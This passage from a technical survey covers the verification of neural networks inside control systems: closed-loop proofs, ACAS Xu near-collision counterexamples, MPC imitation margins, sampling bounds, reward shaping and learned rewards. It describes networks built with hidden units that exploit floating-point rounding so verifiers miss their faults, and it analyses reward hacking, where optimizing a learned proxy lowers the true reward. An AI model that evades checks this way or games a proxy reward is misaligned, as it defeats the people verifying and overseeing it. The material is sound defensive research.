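Suppose the limit is 20, the current concentration is 12, and each unit of the drug adds at most 0.32. The network may then give at most 25 units. The proof that ψ is enough uses induction over the doses and takes about 1,200 lines, mostly because it must show when each dose's effect peaks and that the effect declines afterwards.

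Daggitt and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units to show that the specification can be met, and Marabou confirmed that the network meets it. A network that always outputs a dose of zero would also satisfy ψ, so the proof does not show that the device treats an infection. The guarantee also depends on a simplified model of the body as a single container of blood, and on knowing how quickly the patient absorbs and eliminates the drug.

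The theorem prover does not check Marabou's answer, so a bug in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation could lead to a false theorem. Some verifiers can now produce proofs that another program can check, and Daggitt and colleagues expect to connect these to Vehicle.

### Training a controller together with its proof

Verification after training often fails, as it did with the aircraft networks. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) puts the verifier's bounds into the loss function, so that a loss of zero proves the controlled system is contracting, meaning that any two of its paths approach each other at an exponential rate. A drone with this kind of controller can follow a planned route because the distance between its actual path and the plan keeps shrinking.

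One network learns the controller and another learns how to measure distance, because a drone's ordinary distance from its route may grow at first while the drone tilts to correct its course. The proof must show that a certain matrix meets a condition at every state in a region. As in the ReLU example, interval bounds treat repeated variables as if they were independent, so equivalent ways of writing the condition can give different bounds. In one small example, the usual formula gives a range from −5.75 to 1.5, while an equivalent formula gives −5 to 0, which proves that the value is never positive.

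For a drone with ten state variables, training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer. Checking every extreme combination of the matrix's 100 entries would take 2^100 calculations, but a theorem from 1994 reduces this to 2^10, or 1,024.

The proof does not cover paths that leave the region, and Harapanahalli and colleagues do not prove that the region is invariant. In their simulations, some paths left it, but the controller brought them back. A guarantee for a whole flight therefore needs a further condition. For the constants they used, a sufficient condition is that every state within some distance R of the planned route lies inside the region and the drone starts within about R/7 of the route.

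### Networks that replaced a collision-avoidance table

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows the danger of relying on evidence about the part a network replaced. Its designers used an optimization method to calculate the best advisory for each situation and stored the results in a large table. Researchers later trained 45 networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network outputs "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

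Many researchers proved properties of single outputs for these networks, but Bak and Tran analysed the closed loop. They studied an early prototype of the networks, so their results may not apply to later versions. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory immediately, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, all of which favour the system.

The method works backwards from near collisions. It first rounds positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees, so that the number of network inputs is finite. It then divides all possible near collisions into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, a program calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and runs the networks on the rounded states to find which ones produce the necessary advisory. The program repeats this until no earlier states remain or it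 reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the system's range. In the second case, it has found a path from a normal starting point to a near collision.

Such a path may exist only because of the rounding, so the program replays it with the original networks. If the aircraft miss each other, the program halves the rounding step and searches again. When Bak and Tran tried to cover the full operating range, the program found genuine near collisions, usually in less than a minute.

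In the most worrying one, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft from behind at the same altitude. Their speeds are about 1,100 and 114 feet per second. From the starting positions, one can calculate that they would pass about 4,300 feet apart if neither turned. The networks turn the slow aircraft into the intruder's path:

| Time (seconds) | Distance (feet) | Advisory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61,462 | Clear of conflict |
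| 7 | 54,540 | Weak right turn |
| 30 | 31,859 | Weak right turn |
| 54 | 7,604 | Strong right turn |
| 58 | 3,418 | Weak right turn |
| 61 | 254 | Strong right turn |

In another encounter, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn shortly before the near collision. At that moment, the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but very different inputs to the network.

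Random testing could easily have missed these failures. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulations under the same assumptions. Batches with both aircraft at the same altitude averaged about 17 near collisions. When the vertical distance was changing, the average was 0.07, so most batches would have contained none. Their method also found a failure with the protected aircraft flying at 964 feet per second, while the fastest failure in 150 million simulations of this kind was at 343.

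The safety proof for protected aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second applies only to a system that rounds its inputs before running the networks. An operator who wants this guarantee would also have to deploy the rounding, which would make the networks behave like a large table again.

The counterexamples do not show whether the original table would have made the same mistakes. In one encounter, the networks order a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, and the aircraft still nearly collide, which suggests that the range may be too short. A team could rely on the table's record only if it proved that the networks choose the same advisory as the table in every relevant situation, or that any differences are harmless. Otherwise it has to analyse the closed loop again with the networks in place.

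### Rounding in the deployed network

A verifier usually treats a network as a function of real numbers. The deployed program uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and rounds the result of almost every operation. Manino and colleagues give the example of x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases as x grows when computed with real numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, its value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x.

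Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to exploit such floating-point errors systematically. They took images for which a verifier had reported that no small change could alter the network's label, and adjusted their brightness until the verifier's claim only just held. They then searched for small changes that altered the label in the actual software, and found them in 82 of 320 cases.

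Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that the difference can be much larger if someone designs the network to exploit it. They added hidden units that detect how a computer does its arithmetic. One unit calculates 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. The answer is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, which has too few digits to store 2^24 + 1 exactly. Other units detect the order of addition. In 32-bit arithmetic, if a computer adds 512 ones, then adds 2^24 and subtracts it, the result is 512. If it starts with 2^24, adds the ones and then subtracts 2^24, the result is 0 because each added 1 is lost to rounding.

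They connected these detectors to a network that recognises handwritten digits, so that certain results make it give wrong answers. The network's accuracy then depends on the software, the hardware and even the number of images that the computer processes together. For one of the detectors, it was:

| Software and processor | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11% | 0.11% |
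| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |

Szász and colleagues tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers. All ten found the danger in this network, but six missed a second detector of addition order, and all ten missed a third, as well as the detector of 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. The third order detector never changed the network's answers in the environments tested, but it could in others. These verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, and their bounds are correct for the network as a function of real numbers, but the deployed network computes a different function because its arithmetic is also rounded.

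An ordinary network has no such detectors, and rounding affects it much less. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested an existing certifier that has a formal correctness proof for real arithmetic. For three normally trained image networks, he found false certificates only for input changes of about 0.000002 or less, and none at the standard sizes of 0.141 to 0.3. He then added a large constant inside one network and subtracted its effect later. In real arithmetic, this leaves the network almost unchanged, and its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But rounding errors grew about a millionfold, and 24 of the 9,549 certificates for test images were false. The certifier could not distinguish the two networks because it does not account for rounding.

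For a network from a trusted source, the risk is probably small if ψ holds by a comfortable margin. Suppose a verifier proves that the car's network deviates from the ideal output by less than 1.24, while the system-level proof allows 1.25. The deployed network satisfies ψ if rounding changes its output by no more than 0.01. An engineer must still justify the 0.01 bound, since Jia and Rinard warn that an arbitrary safety margin provides no guarantee.

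Murray's method calculates such a figure for image classifiers. It requires the winning label's score to lead by enough to cover both the change in the image and the worst possible rounding. A check takes milliseconds per image. Fewer images pass, but the loss is small for all his models except those trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For those models, further measurements before deployment recover most of the loss. The method covers only networks with simple layers and activation functions that introduce no rounding, such as ReLU, and it assumes the hardware follows the standard rules for rounding.

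Another option is to verify the program that will actually run. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 tasks based on neural network code. On average, the tools returned a correct verdict on 11% of the tasks, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest, so about one verdict in five was wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

Keeping the deployment environment fixed is easier today. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are valid for the deployed network if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations. The operator then can't use hardware that adds numbers in an unpredictable order, and must repeat the verification after changing the processor, software library or number of inputs processed together.

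Engineers can also restrict the numbers inside the network to multiples of a fixed step. If the step is more than twice the largest possible error, rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error. Jia and Rinard point out that researchers know much less about training and verifying such networks than about ordinary ones.

A runtime checker largely avoids the problem because it tests the number that the deployed network has just produced. Only the checker's own short calculation needs a rounding analysis.

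## Treating the network's error as a bounded disturbance

Some networks replace a term that engineers can already compute or measure, such as the output of a slow algorithm or the force of the air on a drone. ψ can then be a limit on the difference between the network's output and the term it replaces. The engineer designs the rest of the system to tolerate any error up to a bound η and shows that the network's error stays below η. In the crosswind car example, the network replaced a simple formula and the bound was 1.25. When the replaced term is too complicated for a verifier, the evidence for the bound usually comes from samples, so the guarantee depends on what those samples can establish.

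### Replacing a slow optimizer

At every time step, model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the system to find the sequence of inputs that minimizes an objective function over a fixed number of future steps, subject to limits on the states and inputs. It applies only the first input, then measures the new state and repeats the optimization. This optimization can take longer than one time step. Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control*, review methods that train a network to imitate the optimizer. They warn that the controller's guarantees are lost unless the method is designed to preserve them.

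The usual safety proof for MPC shows that a valid plan always exists by reusing the previous one. Removing the input just applied and adding one from a simple backup controller at the end gives a valid plan for the new state. This argument assumes that the system arrives exactly where the plan predicted. If a network chooses a slightly wrong input, the system arrives somewhere else, and the rest of the old plan may violate a constraint.

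Small errors matter because the optimal plan often reaches the limit of a constraint, where a small error can violate it. Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026), in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, trained a network to imitate an MPC controller for two connected water tanks. Only 38.56% of the network's plans met all the constraints, even on the 6,372 starting states used to train it.

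Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, solve this problem by making the plans keep a margin from every limit. Suppose an input error of at most η can use up at most a fraction ε of the permitted range at the next step. Suppose also that a feedback law can shrink the effect of the error by a factor r, below 1, at each later step. The plan for k steps ahead must then keep a margin of

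ε_k = ε(1 + r + r² + … + r^(k−1)).

After one time step, step k + 1 of the old plan becomes step k of the new one, where the required margin is smaller by ε·r^k. The latest error's effect at that step is also at most ε·r^k, so the old plan, corrected by the feedback law, still satisfies the limits. A further condition on the last planned state ensures that the plan can be extended by one step.

The resulting theorem applies to every starting state for which a valid plan exists. If each input error is at most η, the existence of a valid plan is an invariant, meaning that one also exists at every later step. The system also always stays within its limits, and its state converges to a small region around the target. The theorem holds regardless of what causes the errors, so it serves as the second proof in the two-part rule. The first proof must show that the network's output is within η of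 the MPC controller's output in every state for which a valid plan exists.

### From design to validation

Hertneck and colleagues' procedure has six steps:

1. Calculate how far an input error can move the state and how quickly feedback shrinks the effect.
2. Choose η.
3. Design the MPC controller with the necessary margins. If the condition on the last planned state fails, reduce η.
4. Compute the controller's output for many states and train a network on the results.
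5. Simulate the system under the network from random starting states, and compare the network's output with the controller's at every step.
6. If the error exceeds η in too many runs, return to step 4.

The method was applied to a simulated chemical reactor that has to be held at an unstable operating point by adjusting the flow of coolant. The flow can range from 0 to 2, and the limit on the network's error was set at η = 0.0051, about 0.25% of that range. With ε = 0.0022 and r ≈ 0.9956, the margin grows from 0.2% of the permitted range after one step to about 27% after 180 steps, the full length of a plan. An older way of calculating margins would have allowed an error of at most 10^−41, which is far too small to achieve by training. The accuracy the network needs therefore depends heavily on the design around it.

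The training set contained 1.6 million states, and the network had only 102 hidden units. In validation, a run succeeded if the error stayed within η at every step until the reactor reached a region near the target, where a simple controller with its own proof could take over. Of 34,980 runs, 99.87% succeeded. The reactor may still have behaved well in the rest, but the theorem doesn't cover them. Hertneck and colleagues concluded with 99% confidence that the reactor is stable and stays within its limits for at least 99% of starting states drawn from the same distribution.

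The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a four-core computer. The network then needed 3 milliseconds per decision. The optimizer had needed 0.71 seconds on average, which is longer than the 0.1 seconds between the reactor's control steps.

### How much a clean test establishes

The statistics apply to whole runs because the states within a run depend on one another, whereas runs from independently chosen starting states are independent. Hertneck and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed proportion is likely to be from the true one. In its one-sided form, it states that after n runs, with confidence 1 − δ, the true failure rate exceeds the observed rate by at most

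√(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For 10,000 runs without a failure and 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), this gives a failure rate of at most 1.5%. Hertneck and colleagues' two-sided form replaces 1/δ with 2/δ and gives 1.6%.

An exact calculation gives a lower limit. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 0.01 and solving for q gives 1 − 0.01^(1/n), or about 4.6/n. For 10,000 runs the limit is 0.046%, about 33 times lower than Hoeffding's. Hoeffding's formula is looser because it has to hold for every failure rate, including rates near 50%, where results vary most between tests.

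| Runs without a failure | Hoeffding limit (one-sided) | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 0.46% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 0.046% |
| 100,000 | 0.48% | 0.0046% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.15% | 0.00046% |

To show that the failure rate is below 0.1%, an engineer needs about 4,600 runs without a failure using the exact formula, but 2.3 million using Hoeffding's. The exact formula also works when some runs fail. In the reactor test, about 45 runs failed, so the exact formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate of roughly 0.18%, instead of the 1% that Hertneck and colleagues reported.

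Both formulas assume a single test whose size was fixed in advance. A network that is worse than the limit passes this test with a probability of at most 1%. If a team retrains and tests ten such networks, the chance that at least one passes can be almost 10%. Step 6 of the procedure can lead to this problem, as can Hertneck and colleagues' rule that a team may add runs until the test succeeds. A team that plans for ten attempts, each with new runs, can keep the overall risk at 1% by testing each network at 99.9% confidence. This raises the exact limit for 10,000 clean runs only from 0.046% to 0.069%.

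### Per run, from these starting states

A limit of 0.046% applies to the next run from a randomly chosen starting state and gives no assurance about any particular one. The failures may all lie in one corner of the operating range, so a plant that starts there every morning could fail every time.

The limit also depends on the distribution of starting states in the test. If starting states fall in the failing part of the range 20 times as often in real use as in the test, the limit rises from 0.046% to 0.92%. An attacker who can choose the starting state can make the failure rate 100%.

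The limit on failures applies to each run, not to each day or machine. At a failure rate of 0.046% per run, a fleet that makes 1,000 runs a day has a 37% chance of at least one failure each day. A test run also ends when the system reaches its target. If operators change the target halfway through a run, the system can enter states that the test never reached.

Finally, the runs take place in a simulator. The result carries over to the real system only if the simulator is accurate, or if the design reserves part of its error tolerance for the difference between the simulator and the real system.

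### A robot arm and an impact wrench

Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2020), in *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, divided the tolerance this way for an industrial robot arm. Their controller can absorb a total disturbance w at each step. One part of w covers the difference between the model and the real arm, and the rest covers the network's error. To set the first part, they compared the arm's movements with the model's predictions. The largest difference they saw was 0.06, and they designed for 0.1 as a precaution. This part of the argument also depends on samples, because a movement they didn't try could produce a larger difference.

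The network received 11 numbers describing the positions and speeds of four joints and the target for the hand. It had about 5 million parameters, and its training set contained about 50 million examples. It responded in about a millisecond, roughly 200 times faster than the optimizer, so the arm could update its plan every 40 milliseconds instead of every 400.

However, the network met the error limit at only about 90% of the sampled points, and the guarantee needs it to do so at every step of a run. If the steps were independent, a 50-step run would stay within the limit with a probability of 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Errors at neighbouring steps are probably related, so the true figure may be much higher, but Nubert and colleagues acknowledge that 90% is not enough for a high-probability guarantee on whole runs. They saw no failures in their reported experiments, although the arm sometimes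 exceeded its acceleration limits, mainly because of measurement noise and a strong feedback term. The evidence that the controller works on the arm therefore comes mostly from these experiments rather than from the theorem.

*Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (Benazet, Ricca and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a power tool that tightens bolts with up to 40 hammer blows a second. The controller has to update the motor's torque every millisecond, but the optimizer took 116 milliseconds on average, even on a desktop processor. The network took 0.24 milliseconds. In 97.99% of 35,000 simulated runs, its error stayed below 2% of the output range at every step. Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 97.1% on the true proportion, with 99% confidence, and an exact binomial calculation raises that bound to about 97.8%.

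This result bounds the network's error in imitating the controller, not the risk of breaking a constraint. Hertneck and colleagues' controller keeps margins large enough for any error up to η. The wrench's controller has no such margins, and its limits on the hammer are soft, so the optimizer may exceed them for a penalty. So no theorem shows that an error of 2% is harmless. In simulation, the network did keep the hammer within its limit over 40 consecutive blows, while the conventional speed controller repeatedly exceeded it.

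In the hardware test, the spring inside the wrench should have been twisted by 0.2 radians at each blow, but with the network in control, the twist settled at about 0.16. Benazet and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a mismatch between the model and the hardware. A network that imitated the controller perfectly would probably have had a similar offset.

### A learned force near the ground

A network can also replace a term in the model of the physical world. When a drone flies close to the ground, the air that its rotors push down changes the forces on it in ways that are hard to predict. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Lander*, describe the drone's motion by

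m·(dv/dt) = m·g + R·f_u + f_a.

Here m is the mass, v the velocity, g the acceleration due to gravity, f_u the thrust of the rotors, R the drone's orientation, and f_a the force from the air not included in f_u. The other terms are known or measured in flight, so an engineer can calculate f_a afterwards and use the results as training data. A simple controller assumes that f_a is zero. Shi and colleagues instead estimate it with a network and subtract the estimate, f̂_a, from the thrust the controller would otherwise request.

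To analyse the tracking error, they combine the errors in velocity and position into one quantity, s = (velocity error) + Λ·(position error). With the network in place, s follows

m·(ds/dt) = −K·s + (f_a − f̂_a),

where Λ and K are positive gains that the engineer chooses. The first term on the right pulls s towards zero, and the network's error pushes it away. If the error never exceeds ε_m, s shrinks until it is at most ε_m/K, and the position error shrinks until it is at most ε_m/(ΛK).

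The full theorem needs a correction because the controller uses the network's estimate to choose the motor speeds, but the network needs those speeds to estimate the air's force. Shi and colleagues avoid this circularity by giving the network the previous motor commands. With everything else fixed, repeating the calculation converges to a consistent answer if the network's Lipschitz constant L_a, multiplied by the factor that converts forces into motor commands, is below 1. If the product is 0.5, for example, each repetition halves the remaining discrepancy. Shi and colleagues keep L_a small by using spectral normalization during training.

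The theorem makes three assumptions: the planned path has bounded position, velocity and acceleration; the motor commands change by at most ρ‖s‖ from one step to the next; and the network's error is at most ε_m over the whole range of states and commands. If K is greater than L_a·ρ, the position error then shrinks exponentially to at most

ε_m / (Λ(K − L_a·ρ)).

Suppose the network's largest error is 0.5 newtons, Λ = 2, K = 6 and L_a·ρ = 1. The drone then ends up within 0.5/(2 × 5) = 0.05 metres of its path. Doubling the largest error doubles this bound.

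The second assumption is questionable. It implies that the motor commands stop changing whenever s is zero, but a drone that follows a curved path perfectly must still change them. Shi and colleagues' argument for the assumption supports only a small constant limit on the change. If that limit is c, the same proof still works, but the final distance becomes (ε_m + L_a·c)/(ΛK).

Only the third assumption concerns the network, and Shi and colleagues do not measure ε_m. They cite evidence that networks perform well on new data from almost the same distribution as the training data, but this evidence concerns typical errors, not the largest one. The network has 12 inputs, and its training data came from one flight of about 350 seconds. Limiting L_a bounds the error between training points only if someone also knows how abruptly the true force can change.

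A weaker guarantee doesn't require ε_m. If the true force never exceeds F and the software limits the network's output to F, the error is at most 2F, however badly the network is trained. For the simple controller, which estimates the force as zero, the same theorem guarantees a distance of at most F/(ΛK). The network more than doubles this guaranteed distance in the worst case, so only evidence about its accuracy can justify using it.

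In Shi and colleagues' flight tests, the simple controller left the drone with a height error of 0.13 metres on landing, and the network removed it. The network also reduced sideways drift by up to 90%. On a path that crossed the edge of a table, where the force changes suddenly, it cut the height error from 0.153 to 0.027 metres. Without spectral normalization, the network sometimes produced unexpected outputs that led to a crash. These results show that the network's errors were small on the paths tested, but not how large they could be elsewhere.

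### How a network's errors change its inputs

A network in a closed loop can have a low average error on its training data just because the data leave out the states it will drive the system into, as with the steering network that drifts to the left.

Consider a system with one state x and the rule x_next = 0.5x + u. The state returns to 0 when u = 0, so an expert who starts at 0 always chooses u = 0, and every training example has x = 0. Suppose a network learns the rule u = 0.6x + 0.001. Its error on the training data is only 0.001. But when the network chooses u, the state follows x_next = 1.1x + 0.001. Starting from 0, it reaches about 1.2 after 50 steps and 138 after 100.

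*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this problem can be unavoidable when a learner is given only an expert's runs and not the system's equations. For some stable systems with smooth experts, any learner that produces a smooth, deterministic controller can have an error in use that exceeds the error achievable on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The proof uses two systems that can't be told apart from the data, and a controller that imitates the expert well must make one of them unstable. In an experiment on such a system, doing nothing eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned controllers.

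They also prove that simple imitation works well if the expert's data are spread out enough. In the example above, a few training points at x = 1 would have shown that the network's response there was wrong by about 0.6. Engineers who imitate an MPC controller can get such data easily because they have a model and can compute the correct output for any state. Hertneck and colleagues trained on a grid covering the whole range, and Nubert and colleagues combined random states with states from simulated runs.

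Testing on random states still isn't enough. Suppose the error exceeds η in only 0.05% of states, and those states surround the point where the system settles. The network passes 99.95% of the tests, but every run ends where the error exceeds η. Testing the network in full runs of the system detects this, because those runs visit the states that the system reaches with the network in place.

### Extending the bound to a whole region

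A guarantee for every run from a region, rather than for most runs, requires an induction. It needs three facts:

- the system starts in the region
- the network's error is at most η at every state in the region
- from every state in the region, any error of at most η leaves the system in the region.

Together they ensure that the system stays in the region, so the network can drive it only to states that the bound covers.

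Wang and colleagues prove the third fact for their water tanks with a short calculation. Let V be the lowest possible cost of bringing the tanks from their current state to the target. If the network's corrected plan always meets the constraints and is never much more expensive than the best one, then

V_next ≤ ρV + β,

where ρ is below 1 and β depends on the extra cost that the network may cause. With ρ = 0.9 and β = 1, for example, the region where V is at most 10 is safe, because the next value is at most 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10.

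The second fact is the harder one to establish. Wang and colleagues estimate the cost of the network's plans from 165 samples in each part of the region. This gives 99% confidence that their bound holds for at least 95% of the states in that part. They point out that this doesn't establish stability by itself, because the induction fails at the first state that violates the bound.

Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, obtain a bound for every state by combining samples with Lipschitz constants. If the network's error at a training point is at most e, its error at a distance d from that point is at most

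e + (L_MPC + L_N)·d,

where L_MPC and L_N are the Lipschitz constants of the MPC controller and the network. For a reactor with four state variables, they wanted a total error of at most 0.05 and allowed 0.01 at the training points. With L_MPC = 3.15 and L_N = 3.5, every state had to be within 0.04/6.65 = 0.006 of a training point. This required 6.4 million points. The MPC controller's margins provide the third fact, so the induction covers every state for which the optimizer can find a plan.

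The bound still depends partly on sampling. Alsmeier and colleagues can calculate an upper limit for L_N from the network's weights, but they estimated L_MPC by testing how quickly the controller's output changed at 10,000 points. The trained network's error at the training points was 0.0014, so the error bound of 0.05 would hold for an L_MPC of up to about 4.6. If the controller's output changes faster than that somewhere between the tested points, the bound may not hold there. The output may also change abruptly where the best plan meets a different constraint, and a training point on the other side of such a boundary gives no bound. In 16,000 control steps from new starting states, the largest error was below 0.001, which suggests the bound is very conservative for this reactor.

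The number of points also limits the method to small systems. Halving the distance between points doubles their number for each input, which multiplies the total by 16 for this reactor's four inputs and by 2,048 for a controller with 11 inputs, such as the robot arm's.

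## Replacing a term in an objective with a learned model

A controller with an error tolerance of η can tolerate errors of up to η in any direction. A learned term in an objective is harder to handle because an optimizer searches for the inputs with the highest scores, and an input can score highly either because it is good or because the network overestimates its value.

Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and a network scores them with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the network overrates the highest-scoring plan by about 3.2 with 1,000 plans and by about 4.9 with a million. The network is equally accurate either way, but the search selects the plan with the largest error, and the largest of a million errors is usually bigger than the largest of 1,000.

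If the learned score is never wrong by more than η for any input, the highest-scoring plan is at most 2η worse than the best one, but learned objectives rarely come with such a bound. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) report in *Correlated Proxies* that in many realistic cases the score can differ from the designers' real goal by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. Without a bound, a guarantee needs either an objective in which the network's errors cancel or a limit on how far the optimizer can move from familiar behaviour.

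### Policies, rewards and reference policies

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to increase its return, the sum of the rewards it collects. A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1.

For many tasks, nobody can write the reward as a formula. A chatbot's developers can't define a good answer exactly, so they train a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an answer, and use its output as the reward. They usually also penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy, whose behaviour they already accept. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy π and a reference policy β, it is

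KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a)·ln(π(a)/β(a)),

where the sum runs over all actions a. Its unit is the nat. If the reference policy takes an action once in 22,026 times and the new policy always takes it, the divergence is ln 22,026 = 10 nats. If the reference policy never takes the action, the divergence is infinite. The order matters, since KL(β‖π) is generally a different number.

The developers then maximise the reward minus λ·KL(π‖β), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Both the reward and β can be learned models. Engineers sometimes add another learned term to speed up training, and a proof about that term holds for every network.

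### Shaping rewards

Rewards are often rare. A robot in a maze may get one only at the exit, so it has little to learn from early in training. Engineers can add a shaping reward for progress, as estimated by a network, but a badly designed one changes the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles because it received a bonus for moving towards its destination but no penalty for moving away.

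Their solution is potential-based shaping. Let Φ(s) be any function that assigns a number to each state, such as a network's estimate of how promising the state is. For a move from s to s′, the program adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Over T steps, with discounting, these additions come to

(γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)) + γ(γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)) + … = γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s0),

because the terms for all the states in between cancel. If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the term γ^T·Φ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows. Shaping then changes the return by exactly −Φ(s0). The policy has no influence on the starting state, so the return of every policy changes by the same amount and the best policies stay the best. The gaps between policies also stay the same, so a policy within 0.1 of the best shaped return is within 0.1 of the best original return.

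For example, let γ = 0.9 and suppose a network assigns 2 to the start, 0 to the exit and a far too high 100 to a dead end between them. A robot that goes straight to the exit gets a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2. A robot that visits the dead end first gets 0.9 × 100 − 2 = 88 on the way in and 0.9 × 0 − 100 = −100 on the way out. The second reward is multiplied by γ because it comes one step later, so the total is 88 − 0.9 × 100 = −2, the same as for the direct route.

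This guarantee is unconditional in the network. Its conditions concern the program around it:

- The shaping term uses the same γ as the return.
- Φ is bounded, which the program can ensure by clipping the network's output.
- If the task can end, Φ counts as 0 in every final state. Otherwise, a robot that could end the task in the dead end would keep the 88.
- If training changes Φ during an episode, the program subtracts the same number for a state that it used when the robot arrived there.

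Ng and colleagues also proved that any other bonus that depends only on the state, the action and the next state changes the optimal policy in some environment. An engineer who adds a network's raw output to the reward therefore needs a separate argument that the optimal policy stays the same in their environment.

The proof covers which policies are best, but not whether training finds one. A bad Φ can direct early exploration to the wrong places, and a run that stops early may then end with a worse policy than it would have found without shaping.

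### A bound for learned rewards

When a network replaces the reward itself, its errors no longer cancel. Laidlaw and colleagues call the learned or hand-written score the proxy reward and the designers' real goal the true reward. They define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy and ending up with less true reward than a base policy, which serves as the reference. Their theorem limits how much true reward the new policy can lose:

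true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r.

The true gain is the new policy's average true reward minus the base policy's, divided by the standard deviation of the true reward under the base policy. The proxy gain is the same quantity for the proxy reward. The number r is the correlation between the two rewards over the states and actions that the base policy visits, and it must be positive. The last quantity is the chi-squared divergence

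χ² = Σ (μ_new − μ_base)² / μ_base,

where the sum runs over all pairs of a state and an action. Here μ is a policy's occupancy, the share of its time that it spends in a given state taking a given action, with later steps discounted. A policy that gives up half of what the base policy does and does the other half twice as often has χ² = 1.

We can prove the theorem by first rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, (proxy − r × true), then has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can move the average of a quantity with variance V by at most √(V·χ²). So proxy gain − r × true gain is at most √((1 − r²)·χ²), and rearranging gives the result.

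With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the square root is 0.6. A proxy gain of 0.9 then guarantees a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375. A proxy gain of 0.5 guarantees no improvement, since the bound is −0.125. The same inequality limits the proxy gain to √χ², so the best possible guarantee also depends on r:

| r | Proxy gain needed for any guarantee (χ² = 1) | Best possible guarantee (χ² = 1) |
|---|---|---|
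| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.87 |

The component specification ψ is therefore "the network's output correlates with the true reward at r or more on the base policy's behaviour". Unlike a bound on the error at every state, this concerns averages, so test data can provide evidence for it. The χ² term accounts for the distribution shift the optimizer causes. If the new policy spends half its time on something the base policy does 1% of the time, χ² is at least about 24, and with r = 0.8 the proxy gain must exceed 2.9 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees anything. If the new policy does something the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

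Maximising the right-hand side is safe in principle, because the base policy scores 0 and the best policy can't score lower. But it may not produce any improvement. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero.

### Estimating the correlation

The definition of r includes the true reward, which the designers replaced because they couldn't compute it. They may still be able to measure it on a sample, for instance by paying experts to judge some of the base policy's actions carefully. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, suggest calculating the correlation on such a sample, with a standard confidence interval.

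If 100 independent judgements give a correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. The guaranteed gain never falls as the correlation rises, so the engineer can calculate it from the lower end of the interval. In the example, this reduces the guaranteed gain from 0.375 to about 0.28.

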